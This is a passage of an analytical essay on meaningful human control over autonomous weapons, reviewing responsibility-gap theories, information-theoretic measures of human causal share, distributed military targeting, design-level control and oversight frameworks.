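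The advice to look further back is sound, but whether a responsibility gap is a contradiction depends on how it is defined. Many people who worry about these gaps make the weaker claim that a machine has caused a grave harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. That claim is coherent, and calling the harm an accident does not make it less troubling. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* treats the gaps as real and of several kinds, and rejects attempts to dismiss them as a false problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) replaces the old idea with two narrower ones that keep part of it, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

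A control gap exists when an agent has less causal control than the moral control it should have. A machine that is not a moral agent should at least behave as if it had that moral control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks connect the shortfall to risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because they expose others to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who causes an accident because the sun was in their eyes may not have one, however bad the accident is. The acceptable risk can be lower for a machine than for a person. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap, and they can identify it before anyone is hurt.

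This puts the emphasis on prevention, which is an improvement on arguing about blame afterwards, but it also makes human control less central. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list meaningful human control as one of four ways to close a control gap, along with making the machine a moral agent, safety engineering, and social control. A weapon safe enough to pose only acceptable risks might therefore have no control gap, even if nobody controlled it in the sense that campaigners intend. People who object to any machine killing without human control would need an argument that doesn't rest on risk alone.

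### The thermostat objection

Wood objects that people control many things that do not track their moral reasons. One example is an office thermostat that Wood sets to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold, which is a moral reason to turn up the heat. Wood plainly controls the thermostat even though it cannot register that reason.

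Wood also imagines a smarter thermostat, in case the first seems too simple to compare with an autonomous weapon. This one senses how warm its owner feels and learns to allow for clothing and sunlight. On the day of the meeting the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, which is the opposite of what the colleague needs. Wood holds that the owner has neglected a moral duty, perhaps through forgetfulness, but still controls the thermostat, even if its settings can be changed only early in the morning.

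Wood also objects that international law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons or to change their behaviour when new moral information appears. Nobody expects weapons to make decisions, because they only carry out programs that people control. Wood still grants that the 2018 account gives meaningful human control a solid philosophical basis.

The best reply is that tracking is a condition on the whole system, not just the device. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make this point in answer to the worry that no machine will soon understand reasons. Their "systems-at-large" include people, rules and surroundings, any of which can supply the responsiveness that the device lacks. In the office, the system consists of the owner and the thermostat. If the owner thought of the colleague in time, they would change the setting and the room would warm up. Forgetting once does not show a lack of control,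 because guidance control requires only moderate responsiveness. The account can therefore agree with Wood that the thermostat is under control.

The reply also answers the legal objection. The duties of precaution in Article 57 require people, not weapons, to respond to reasons. But an army can meet those duties only if its people and weapons together can respond when the facts change.

So the reply answers both of Wood's objections, but it makes the account more permissive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail tracking because of the robots' limitations. If tracking is judged for the whole system, a crude weapon may pass when a careful commander uses it far from any civilians, and the account then permits much of what Wood permits.

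The two views still differ over what happens after launch. Suppose the colleague calls at noon to say they are coming, but the owner can no longer change the thermostat. Wood would say that the owner still controls it. On the tracking view, the owner had control in the morning but has none over this new problem. The same applies to the commander who cannot recall the weapon after hearing that a repair crew has entered D-14. Tracking gives the better description here because it identifies what is missing, either a radio link or an earlier shutdown time.

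The reply leaves open how large the system may be. If it includes the legislature, almost any weapon belongs to a system that responds to reasons, since the legislature could ban the weapon next year. To avoid this, the account should limit the system to the people and equipment that can affect a particular use of the weapon before it does harm. Neither the 2018 paper nor its 2019 successor sets such a limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that the required degree of responsiveness depends on the context. They do not say whether a weapon and crew that would spare nine out of ten civilian vehicles are responsive enough.

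## Measuring how much the human causes

Neither tracking nor tracing gives a way to calculate how much control a person has, but engineers have tried to develop one. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) calculate the human's causal share of the variation in outcomes. They assume that human control is meaningful only if the human has some causal responsibility for what happens.

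### Entropy

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how hard a result is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, because it takes one yes-or-no question to settle it. If a weapon fires at nine out of ten objects it meets, its behaviour has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since "it will fire" is usually a correct guess. If it fires at everything, the entropy is 0. The general formula, in which p(x) is the probability of each possible result, is:

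H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer write it H(X/Y), where the slash means "given". If X is tomorrow's weather, no uncertainty remains when Y is a forecast that is always right, and all of it remains when Y is an unrelated coin toss.

In the model, the human and the machine both gather information, analyse it and choose an action, and the system then carries out an action. Y₁…Yₘ are the machine's sensor readings, Yₐ is its analysis, Yₛ is the action it selects, and Z is the action that the system finally carries out. The human's share is:

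Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

The human's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who had seen everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. Under the model's assumption that nothing else adds randomness, any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The share is 0 if the machine's data predict the outcome perfectly and 1 if they don't help predict it at all.

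### A weapon with a human at the controls

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that labels each object it detects as a target or a non-target. An operator sees the label, combines it with their own observation and decides whether to engage. Since the operator can overrule either label, the outcome is the operator's choice, X. The operator's share is then H(X/Y) ÷ H(X), where Y is the machine's label.

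In their numerical example, one object in five is a real target. The human and the machine observe different properties, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and neither property separates targets from non-targets perfectly. *Detection sensitivity*, written d′, is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average for non-targets. An observer with no bias towards either answer is right about 69 percent of the time at a d′ of 1 and about 87 percent at 2.3. The example assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is.

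If the machine's d′ is more than twice the human's, the human's share falls below 20 percent, and above three times it is close to zero. If both have the same sensitivity, the human's share is 40 to 60 percent when that sensitivity is high and 60 to 80 percent when it is low, because a poor machine adds little to what the human can see. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when the human holds major functions, as the operator does in this example by making the final decision on every shot. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only veto it, because the same person decides with the same information.

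This supports the complaint that a human "in the loop" may contribute very little. But the human's share is low because the operator is assumed to be rational, and a rational person defers to a better instrument. Nobody should want an operator to overrule an accurate sensor just to raise that share. A machine that is poorly matched to its operator can also raise it. When the machine's d′ was three times the human's, the share was under 10 percent if both needed similar evidence before calling something a target. It rose to between 40 and 50 percent if their thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten, because the operator could no longer simply accept the machine's labels.

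The model also ignores time, so an operator with six seconds to decide gets the same share as one with an hour.

### Coin tosses and independent checks

For example, suppose a machine recommends "strike" half the time, and the human goes against its recommendation in a random 5 percent of cases. Strikes still happen half the time, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. The human's share is therefore about 29 percent. The table gives the share for other kinds of behaviour.

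| What the human does (illustration) | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0% |
| Departs from its advice at random in 1% of cases | 8% |
| Departs from its advice at random in 5% of cases | 29% |
| Tosses a coin every time | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% |
| Ignores a machine that is right 90% of the time, and is always right | 47% |

An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score without judging anything. The formula counts anything the machine's data cannot predict as the human's contribution, whether it comes from careful thought, carelessness or chance. Someone who reverses every recommendation scores zero, because the recommendation still predicts the outcome perfectly.

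The person in the last row never looks at the machine's advice, so the machine affects none of the decisions. Yet the human's share is under half, because both observe the same targets and usually agree. If the machine were always right too, the share would be zero, even though the human had checked every target independently. The proof in Douer and Meyer's appendix leaves out this agreement by treating the choices of a human who relies on their own observation as statistically independent of the machine's labels, which is true only if the labels are almost worthless. A low share is therefore weak evidence that an operator is rubber-stamping.

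The weapon example excludes coin-tossing by assuming a rational operator. The general formula has no such assumption, and real people's decisions contain some noise.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so students couldn't be sure which items were defective. A red or green square showed the output of a classification system, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

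The experimenters gave half the students a d′ of 2.3 and the other half a d′ of 1 by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Every student did 100 trials with an accurate system (d′ of 2.3) and 100 with a less accurate one (d′ of 1). The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice. In a second experiment, 30 other students with a d′ of 1 used two accurate systems, one of which was set so cautiously that it flagged 65 percent of good items as defective.

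The predicted share assumes an ideal decision-maker, while the measured share comes from the students' actual choices. Felt responsibility is the students' own rating of their contribution, from 1 to 7.

| Student's ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
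| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate but over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the average measured shares correlate at 0.98 with the model's predictions and at 0.94 with felt responsibility. The model predicts well which conditions produce higher shares, but it can underestimate their size. When students with low ability used an accurate system, their measured share was more than three times the prediction in both experiments.

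Douer and Meyer found that these students overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. They reached a combined d′ of 2.0 with the system's help, but the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Overruling it increased their causal share but made their decisions worse, which is a milder version of the coin-toss problem in real data. It is also the reverse of automation bias, because the students trusted the system too little.

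How responsible the students felt depended most on how good the system seemed, and less on what they had actually contributed. If this holds for weapons, operators who think highly of their software may feel little responsibility even when their own decisions matter. Applying the result to weapons is a big step, however, because the participants were mostly engineering students and learned after each choice whether they had been right.

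### Judging a single decision

An average over many trials is of limited use in investigating one strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for a single event. The first estimates the human's share of the information behind the decision by comparing what a rational person would believe from the machine's output alone, from their own observation alone, and from both together. The human share is larger the further the combined belief is from the belief based on the machine's output and the closer it is to the one based on the person's own observation. The second, *reasonability*, compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available.

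In their example, a warning system reports a signal, such as a fault or a threat. The probability that the signal is real is 72 percent based on the warning alone, 1 percent based on the user's own observation alone, and 8 percent based on both. The user dismisses the warning, but the signal was real. By this measure, the user supplied 79 percent of the information, but the decision has a reasonability of 1, the maximum, because dismissing the warning was the best choice on the evidence.

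Reasonability scores would reveal many people who decide by tossing a coin, since a clearly worse action scores close to zero. But the score depends only on the action, not on how the person chose it, so someone whose coin happens to land on the better action still scores 1. The information share has a similar weakness because it assumes that the person combined the evidence optimally. An officer who saw contrary evidence and ignored it would get the same share as one who weighed it carefully.

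### Would it have happened anyway?

Another approach is to test whether the outcome would have changed if the person had acted differently. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to be decisive. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. A person whose action was not a cause has a degree of 0.

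Article 36 describes an operator who presses "fire" each time a light comes on. No strike would have happened without the press, so the operator's degree of responsibility is 1. On Douer and Meyer's measure the same operator scores 0, because the light perfectly predicts the shot. Both scores are correct, because the first measures whether the strike needed the operator and the second measures whether the operator's choices added anything to the machine's. The demand for *meaningful* control is closer to the second measure, since the campaigners' complaint was that such an operator is necessary but contributes no judgement.

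Douer and Meyer reject pivotality for designing systems because it applies to a known set of actions with a known result, and designers need an average over future events. Pivotality also gives the full score to anyone who could have prevented the strike single-handedly, including the commander who launched the weapon, so it often cannot distinguish between people in a chain of command.

The measure can also miss differences in power. Suppose a strike goes ahead unless the commander and at least one of two operators object, and all three stay silent. Each has a degree of 1/2, although only the commander's objection is indispensable. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring how many of the groups that could change the outcome include a given person. It uses the Shapley value instead, which averages what each person adds to a group over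 every order in which people might join it. Here it would give the commander two-thirds of the responsibility and each operator one-sixth.

Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the original measure still broadly matches how people assign responsibility. The measure leaves out intentions by design, so it cannot settle moral questions by itself.

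### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, considers a commander who is out of contact when the weapon fires. On this account, a commander controls an outcome if they can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it, and in none if they did not. This requires the outcome to depend on an order, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking requires it to depend on moral reasons.

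A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound controls whether the compound is bombed. If the commander instead orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, the commander does not control which target it hits, because in a similar situation it might hit another target or none. Himmelreich argues that the commander still controls a "probabilistic outcome", which is that the weapon is deployed and bombs some target or no target.

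Two comparisons support the argument. In one, a killer starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies but is plainly responsible. In the other, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky rescue of a climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may not deserve blame but has to answer for taking the risk. Himmelreich concludes that a commander whose drone bombs surrendering soldiers by mistake also has to answer for taking that risk, so a lack of control does not create a responsibility gap.

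This account is persuasive about who has to answer, but its test of control is very easy to pass. The killer's machine is certain to kill someone, so starting it makes a definite difference. "Some target or no target" covers everything that could happen after deployment, so a commander who controls that outcome controls only whether the weapon is deployed, and a reckless launch passes the test as easily as a careful one. Himmelreich treats control as only part of what makes someone responsible, and leaves open how improbable a particular harm can be and still count as part of the outcome the commander controls.

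A stricter version could require the commander to control the size of the risk. A commander would pass if choosing a night launch over a day launch reliably made the weapon less likely to hit a civilian vehicle.

### A weighted score for cyber weapons

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score state-run software that selects its own targets and attacks them without human approval. They give each weapon a mark from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and add these up with different weights:

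- how well the state understands the weapon (0.25)
- how well it can predict the targets (0.25)
- whether people can override the weapon while it operates (0.30)
- how much time they have to intervene (0.10)
- whether an outside body can audit its actions afterwards (0.10)

Half the weight is on understanding and prediction, so this score does reward work done before launch.

Eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states scored between 0.19 and 0.66. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, scored 0.44. A hypothetical defensive system with legal review, detailed logs and a kill switch scored 0.91. The pass mark depends on π, the probability that the weapon's most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian. The pass mark is 0.875 if π is 0.85. It rises to 0.98 if the targets are wholly civilian, which is higher than the hypothetical system's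 score.

Nayak and colleagues have little basis for their weights. They give override the most weight because the EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, and the ICRC also stresses the ability to abort. They cite a study in which panels from the military, foreign policy, NGOs and industry most often chose oversight, predictability and accountability as important values, but that study did not produce numerical weights. Nayak and colleagues call their weights "illustrative, not fitted" and describe an expert panel that could set better ones, but they have not convened it.

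The imaginary system did better than the real operations on every dimension, so the weights do not affect the gap between them. The weights matter more for the pass mark, because a weighted total lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that a weapon with a mark of only 0.60 for override could pass at 0.88 if it had full marks elsewhere. If π is 0.5, their formula lowers the pass mark to 0.63, and a weapon that nobody can stop would pass with 0.70 if it had full marks on the other four dimensions. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require a separate check on each dimension. This makes the total redundant, because any weapon that passes all five checks also reaches the pass mark.

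The marks are also uncertain because they come from public reports on secret operations. Where the reports give no information on a dimension, the weapon gets the lower mark. This makes it easier to find that all eleven operations fail, although Nayak and colleagues write that it works against that finding. They also had a language model mark the same cases in three separate runs. Its marks for the real operations were even lower, with a maximum of 0.37, and its marks for the imaginary system were between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark of 0.875. The finding that the real operations fail is thus fairly robust, but it remains open whether any real weapon could pass.

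### Credit for decisions made before launch

Prior control is hardest to fit into Douer and Meyer's formula. A weapon running without supervision carries out whatever action it selects, so its data predict the outcome perfectly and the human share is zero. A commander who studied the area for a week and one who launched at random would both score zero, because their settings are now part of the machine.

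One could amend the formula by treating the settings as the human's contribution. Suppose a commander confines the weapon to a small area on half its missions, and it never hits a civilian vehicle there. On the other half, it searches a large area and hits one on every fifth mission. Over all missions, the entropy of whether the weapon hits a civilian vehicle is 0.47 bits, and knowing the settings reduces it to 0.36. The commander's choices would then account for about 23 percent of the uncertainty. But if the commander chose the small area every time, the weapon would never hit a civilian vehicle, so there would be no uncertainty and the formula would divide zero by zero. A measure based on variation therefore cannot be used to show the contribution of a commander whose precautions always work.

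We can avoid this problem by comparing the settings the commander chose with others that were available. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" comes close to this comparison, because it averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. Only the person with the live bullets is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A commander who knows the risks and chooses the large area would have a degree of blame of 1/5 for hitting a civilian vehicle, and one who chooses the small area would have none.

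A commander who never asked about civilian traffic could also have a degree of blame near zero, because they thought a mistake almost impossible. Chockler and Halpern note that what a person should have known may matter more in legal arguments than what they did know. For a commander, that would include the weapon's test results and what reconnaissance could have found.

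## Control spread across an organisation: targeting staffs, designers and overseers

A commander relies on other people for test results and reconnaissance, and in a planned air strike those people also make most of the decisions about the target. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Merel Ekelhof (2019) uses such a strike to argue that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do when armed forces attack. Ekelhof had set out the case a year earlier in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), as part of a study based on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

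### A bomb released through cloud

An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. The bombs are JDAMs, which steer themselves to coordinates by satellite navigation. The mission is an example of *deliberate targeting*, in which staff choose and study the target well before the flight. Armed forces use a faster process, *dynamic targeting*, for targets that appear at short notice.

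Before take-off, the pilot receives a package that typically contains six items:

1. a description of the compound
2. its coordinates
3. an estimate of the expected civilian harm, which is low here as long as the planned precautions are in place
4. the recommended number and type of weapons
5. the aim points
6. the weather forecast

The flight then follows six steps.

| Step | What the pilot does | What other people decided earlier |
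|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound | Where the compound is |
| Fix | Relies on the briefing and the aircraft's systems, because cloud hides the compound | That the compound is a military objective |
| Track | Keeps flying towards the release area | Nothing more, since a building does not move |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact | That the strike is lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable |
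| Engage | Presses the release switch when the computer indicates the best moment | Which bombs to use and where they should hit |
| Assess | Reports what is visible, which may be very little | Nothing, and others may have to gather more evidence afterwards |

Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander at headquarters have already gathered intelligence about the target and analysed the law, so the pilot does neither. Because they expect little civilian harm, the pilot may even have permission to release the bombs without asking anyone during the flight. Pressing the switch looks much like what Article 36's hypothetical operator does when a light comes on.

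Ekelhof sees arguments on both sides about whether the pilot has meaningful control. The pilot makes no informed judgement about the compound during the flight, but expects a particular effect on a known target and may have good reason to trust the briefing. Ekelhof sets this dispute aside and finds it more useful to ask how the armed force as an organisation ensures control over its critical targeting decisions. Different people make those decisions at different times, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control" and warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of it could weaken existing law.

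The case is a good argument against any test based only on the person who releases the weapon. Under such a test, either a carefully planned strike would fail or a careless one would pass because a human pressed the switch. However, Ekelhof chose a mission in which the pilot has unusually little to decide. In dynamic targeting, the pilot's part in ensuring that a strike is lawful may be very different, but the pilot may also know less, having received only a patrol area and then a few details about a target by radio. Control is still spread among several people, but they have less time to check one another's work.

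Even on the cloudy night, the pilot gives headquarters a way to stop the strike, which the table does not show. Suppose surveillance shows, ten minutes before release, that families have taken shelter in the compound. The pilot cannot see them, but headquarters can radio an order not to release the bombs. If an armed force replaced the pilot with a machine, it would need some other way to stop the strike.

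### Bringing in the designers

The targeting staff Ekelhof describes can approve a target first and choose a weapon later. That order does not work for a weapon that searches for its own targets, because the choice of weapon partly determines what will be hit. If the weapon's sensors confuse bulldozers with tanks, choosing it puts bulldozers at risk, whatever the staff intended. The staff therefore need to know how its designers built it.

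In 2021 the philosopher Steven Umbrello proposed joining two levels of control. The *operational level* is the targeting process that Ekelhof describes. At the *design level*, engineers build the weapon to meet the conditions of tracking and tracing, so that it responds to human reasons and its actions can be traced to someone who understands them. Planners tell designers which goals the weapon has to serve and which laws and rules of engagement it has to follow, and learn from them what it can do so that they can judge whether it suits a mission. Umbrello wants people who plan operations to sit on design teams, and doesn't want manufacturers to develop and sell autonomous weapons as stand-alone products.

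Umbrello concludes that "full" autonomy is not a problem in itself if both levels work. Even for an unsupervised weapon, people set the goal, the area and the level of acceptable harm, and the weapon chooses only how to pursue the goal within those limits. Soldiers and pilots work under similar constraints, and Umbrello cites a 2012 remark by the Defense Science Board that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is. If the weapon also responds well to the reasons of its designers and commanders, giving it more autonomy could increase human control.

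In one of Umbrello's test cases, a weapon kills civilians. If the deaths are within the harm that planners judged proportionate, responsibility traces back to the plan. If they exceed it, investigators should ask whether the designers made the weapon as responsive as possible to its users' intentions. If the designers did not, people lacked meaningful control over the weapon and should not have deployed it.

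Umbrello's conclusion does not follow from the air strike, though, because staff had examined and approved one particular compound. An uncrewed aircraft could drop the same bombs on the same coordinates with little loss of human judgement, but it would not be an autonomous weapon, because people would have chosen the target. When a weapon chooses the target, staff can approve only an area and a target profile. If the weapon attacks a bulldozer that fits both, nobody has decided to attack that particular bulldozer. Every weapon, however reckless, operates under some plan, so the existence of a plan cannot show that control is sufficient.

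Umbrello concedes that control at the operational level may be too weak for ground weapons, which are likely to meet changing situations that the planners did not foresee. More would then depend on the design. Umbrello therefore suggests that any ban should cover specific types of weapon, with different rules for air, land and sea, rather than autonomy as such. This narrower position is sensible, but aircraft can also search for moving targets, so the distinction between fixed and changing targets seems more important than the one between air and land.

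### The oversight grid

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, also in 2021, added the institutions that supervise armed forces. Their main concern was accountability, the obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum such as a court or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

They describe three ways accountability can fail. In a technical gap, nobody can retrieve the information behind the machine's actions. In a socio-technical gap, the information exists but the operators lack the skill or knowledge to interpret it. In a governance gap, no institution presses people to explain themselves.

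The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a grid with three rows, for the technology, the people using it and the institutions that govern them. Its three columns are the periods before, during and after deployment. Each of the nine boxes should contain some means of control. The table fills in the governance row with Dutch practice.

| Governance layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
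|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Clear rules about who answers to whom | Supervision while forces use weapons | A review that can lead to sanctions |
| What the Netherlands has | A UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The armed forces' own targeting process | An evaluation for parliament, and occasionally a second one after five years |
| Weakness | The mandate does not deal with particular weapons | No independent institution monitors the process | The second evaluation takes place only if the government asks for it |

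Lessons from the Dutch government's reviews of its missions often do not reach the next mandate, because the UN or NATO writes the mandates.

A fully autonomous weapon creates another empty box, in the row for the people using the technology. During a conventional mission, a forward air controller can direct the release of a weapon, but nobody directs the individual actions of a weapon that chooses its own. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum suggest a monitoring process at the governance level, a new means of control for the weapon's users, or a technical mechanism inside the weapon, but leave open which would be enough.

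Their best argument for independent monitoring is that, unless an outsider has a record of the mission, a later review cannot confirm whether the soldiers' reports are accurate. A protected recording that investigators can obtain might solve much of this problem. A live monitor with the power to stop a strike would have no more time than the operator.

The grid helps identify where controls are missing, but it gives little help in judging the controls it lists. The Dutch targeting process, for example, appears in two boxes, as supervision during a mission and as one of the limits that users set beforehand. A mistake in that process could weaken both protections, although the grid makes them look separate.

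### From the first line of code to the last order

Trabucco divides control among software designers, commanders and operators. Trabucco wrote a series of three articles on these groups and summarised it in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security, 2025). In this account, human control consists of judgements that people "embed" in a weapon at every stage of its life.

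Designers choose the learning method, the training data and how the screen presents information. If the data are unrepresentative, the weapon may repeatedly misidentify the same sort of object. Trabucco therefore wants lawyers involved from the start, since otherwise engineers will settle legal questions without noticing.

Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and they restrict where and when it operates and what it can target. They also organise training and maintenance, monitor the weapon, and may need to arrange another legal review if an update changes it substantially. They need to know when the weapon is likely to fail, but they don't need to write software, just as they don't need to understand the physics of a bomb.

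Operators authorise adjustments, watch what the weapon does and stop it if it exceeds its limits. Trabucco accepts that they remain essential but says that in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved. Zamani, writing for the Lieber Institute, similarly calls the operator a "latecomer" whose influence depends on what the design allows.

An example from Trabucco's earlier Modern War Institute essay shows how much designers can influence operators. A screen may report a 95 percent probability that a target is an enemy, or emphasise the 5 percent probability that the target is not. The information is the same, but an operator may approve the strike in the first case and refuse in the second. The designer who chose the wording would have influenced that decision years earlier, without knowing anything about the target.

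In the same essay, Trabucco denied that control belongs to any single stage, or that all the stages together necessarily amount to meaningful control. The 2025 summary describes a chain of judgements and asks governments to specify who exercises them, where and when. That would be an improvement on a general promise of human control, but the summary provides no test of whether the chain is strong enough. Trabucco's fictional Reaper strike went wrong even though designers, a planner and an operator all had a part in it.

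### Many hands

This is the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who should answer for it. According to the German research institute GIGA, international humanitarian law holds the commander who authorises deployment accountable, but no single commander can represent the responsibility of everyone who helped make and use the weapon.

Spreading control can also affect whether people prevent mistakes. Suppose the intelligence for a strike gives the wrong location for a compound, and three people check the location. The table shows how often all three would miss the error under different assumptions.

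| How they check (illustration) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One careful person catches 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Three people each catch 80 percent, using independent sources | 0.8 percent |
| Three people use the same source, so they all miss the same errors | 20 percent |
| Three people use independent sources but each relies on the others and catches only 40 percent | about 22 percent |

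Adding layers can therefore make control far stronger, leave it unchanged or make it slightly worse. The result depends on whether the people in those layers have different information and whether each checks as carefully as they would alone.

The 2003 shootdown of a Tornado jet was closer to the bad cases, since the Patriot crew's one check was hardly independent of the software. The crew could fairly blame the people who had trained and equipped them, and blaming only the crew would have left most of the faults uncorrected.

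### Miller's answer

The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that sharing a task need not make anyone less responsible for it. Miller (2025) begins with *joint action*, in which each person deliberately does their part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each has that end only because the others have it too.

In Miller's example, a soldier sees a man digging in the distance and reports that he is laying a bomb. A drone films him from several angles, analysts confirm the report, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. The analysts report their finding because they expect the operator to act on it, and the operator fires only because the analysts have confirmed what the man is doing. Their shared aim is to kill him if, and only if, they know he is laying a bomb.

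Each of them is individually responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The analyst is not excused by having only supplied information, nor the operator by having only followed an order. The army's rules may make the commander alone officially responsible, but the others remain morally responsible.

On Miller's account, armed forces can also reduce responsibility gaps by redesigning people's roles. When an institution attaches a duty to a role, whoever takes the role acquires a new responsibility. In the Reaper case, the air force could have required a named engineer and a named officer to approve what the software would do if an operator failed to answer in time. Both would then have had a strong reason to make sure that the software treated silence as refusal.

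For very grave outcomes, Miller would consider making whole units criminally liable, even if each member's contribution was too small to count as a crime. Liability could extend to people who failed to stop or report what others were doing, and commanders could face heavier penalties than their subordinates. This might persuade colleagues to check one another, but it might also give them all a reason to conceal errors, so people who report errors would need strong protection.

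The theory fits the drone crew better than it fits designers. The crew know about the man and coordinate their actions to kill him. An engineer who wrote image-recognition software five years earlier may not know the war exists, and it is hard to see how the engineer shares the crew's goal. Miller says designers share responsibility if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was dangerously unpredictable. That is plausible, but negligence explains it more simply than joint action does.

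When software takes over one of the crew's roles, Miller argues, it cannot share the crew's end in the required sense, has no moral duties and cannot be punished. Where software proposes targets, Miller therefore keeps a human analyst, who must verify each one independently, for example by examining close-up footage, and avoid relying too much on the software. Approving a name from a list in 20 seconds would not fulfil that role.

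### Does someone need a switch?

Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation, but could accept supervised weapons under strict conditions. In the easiest of the three situations Miller considers, people have enough time and information to make a reasonable judgement about each target. In another, a mass attack, they cannot judge every attacker, but they can decide whether to let the weapon respond and can stop it during the fighting.

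In the hardest situation, there is one attacker with civilians nearby. An operator could physically press the override but has too little time to decide sensibly whether to. If the weapon does not fire, the attacker may kill very many people. Miller calls this an acute moral dilemma and allows that using the weapon might be justified. The commanders who jointly decided to deploy it would be responsible for the result.

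That concession weakens the case for drawing the line at an override. In the last situation, the override adds almost nothing, and human control depends almost entirely on the commanders' earlier decision. Miller also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override, but an override is useless if an enemy jams the signal or the weapon goes out of range. A weapon with an override could then be as impossible to stop as one without.

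### The layer that cannot be missing

A layer of control is indispensable if the others couldn't make up for its absence. The air strike loses little human control if the pilot makes no judgement about the target, provided that headquarters has approved it properly and can still stop the bombs. Commanders can compensate for a design flaw they know about, for instance by keeping a weapon away from farmland, but not for one that nobody has disclosed. Without outside overseers, people may still control a particular attack, but bad practices are more likely to continue.

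Nobody else can easily replace the people who judge the particular attack. Designers do not know where or when it will happen, overseers usually review it afterwards, and an operator may see only a symbol on a screen. This is compatible with McFarland's conclusion in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that the law does not specify a fixed amount of intervention, but requires that personnel be able to intervene enough to meet whatever legal obligations they would normally have. Davidovic notes growing agreement that people may exercise their judgement before deployment, but still argues for a minimum of human agency in the process that leads to a strike.

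This judgement need not belong to one officer or be made at the tactical level as Roff and Moyes require. A headquarters staff can make it for a fixed target. For a ship's automatic gun, the person who decides that conditions are safe enough to switch on automatic mode may make it. But at least one person with the authority to refuse must know both how the weapon fails and what is in the area. Otherwise, a weapons specialist may know that the sensors confuse bulldozers with tanks while an intelligence officer knows that a repair crew is working nearby. Both can do their jobs well, and the weapon can still kill the crew because nobody put the two facts together.

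## Different weapons, different human roles: Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

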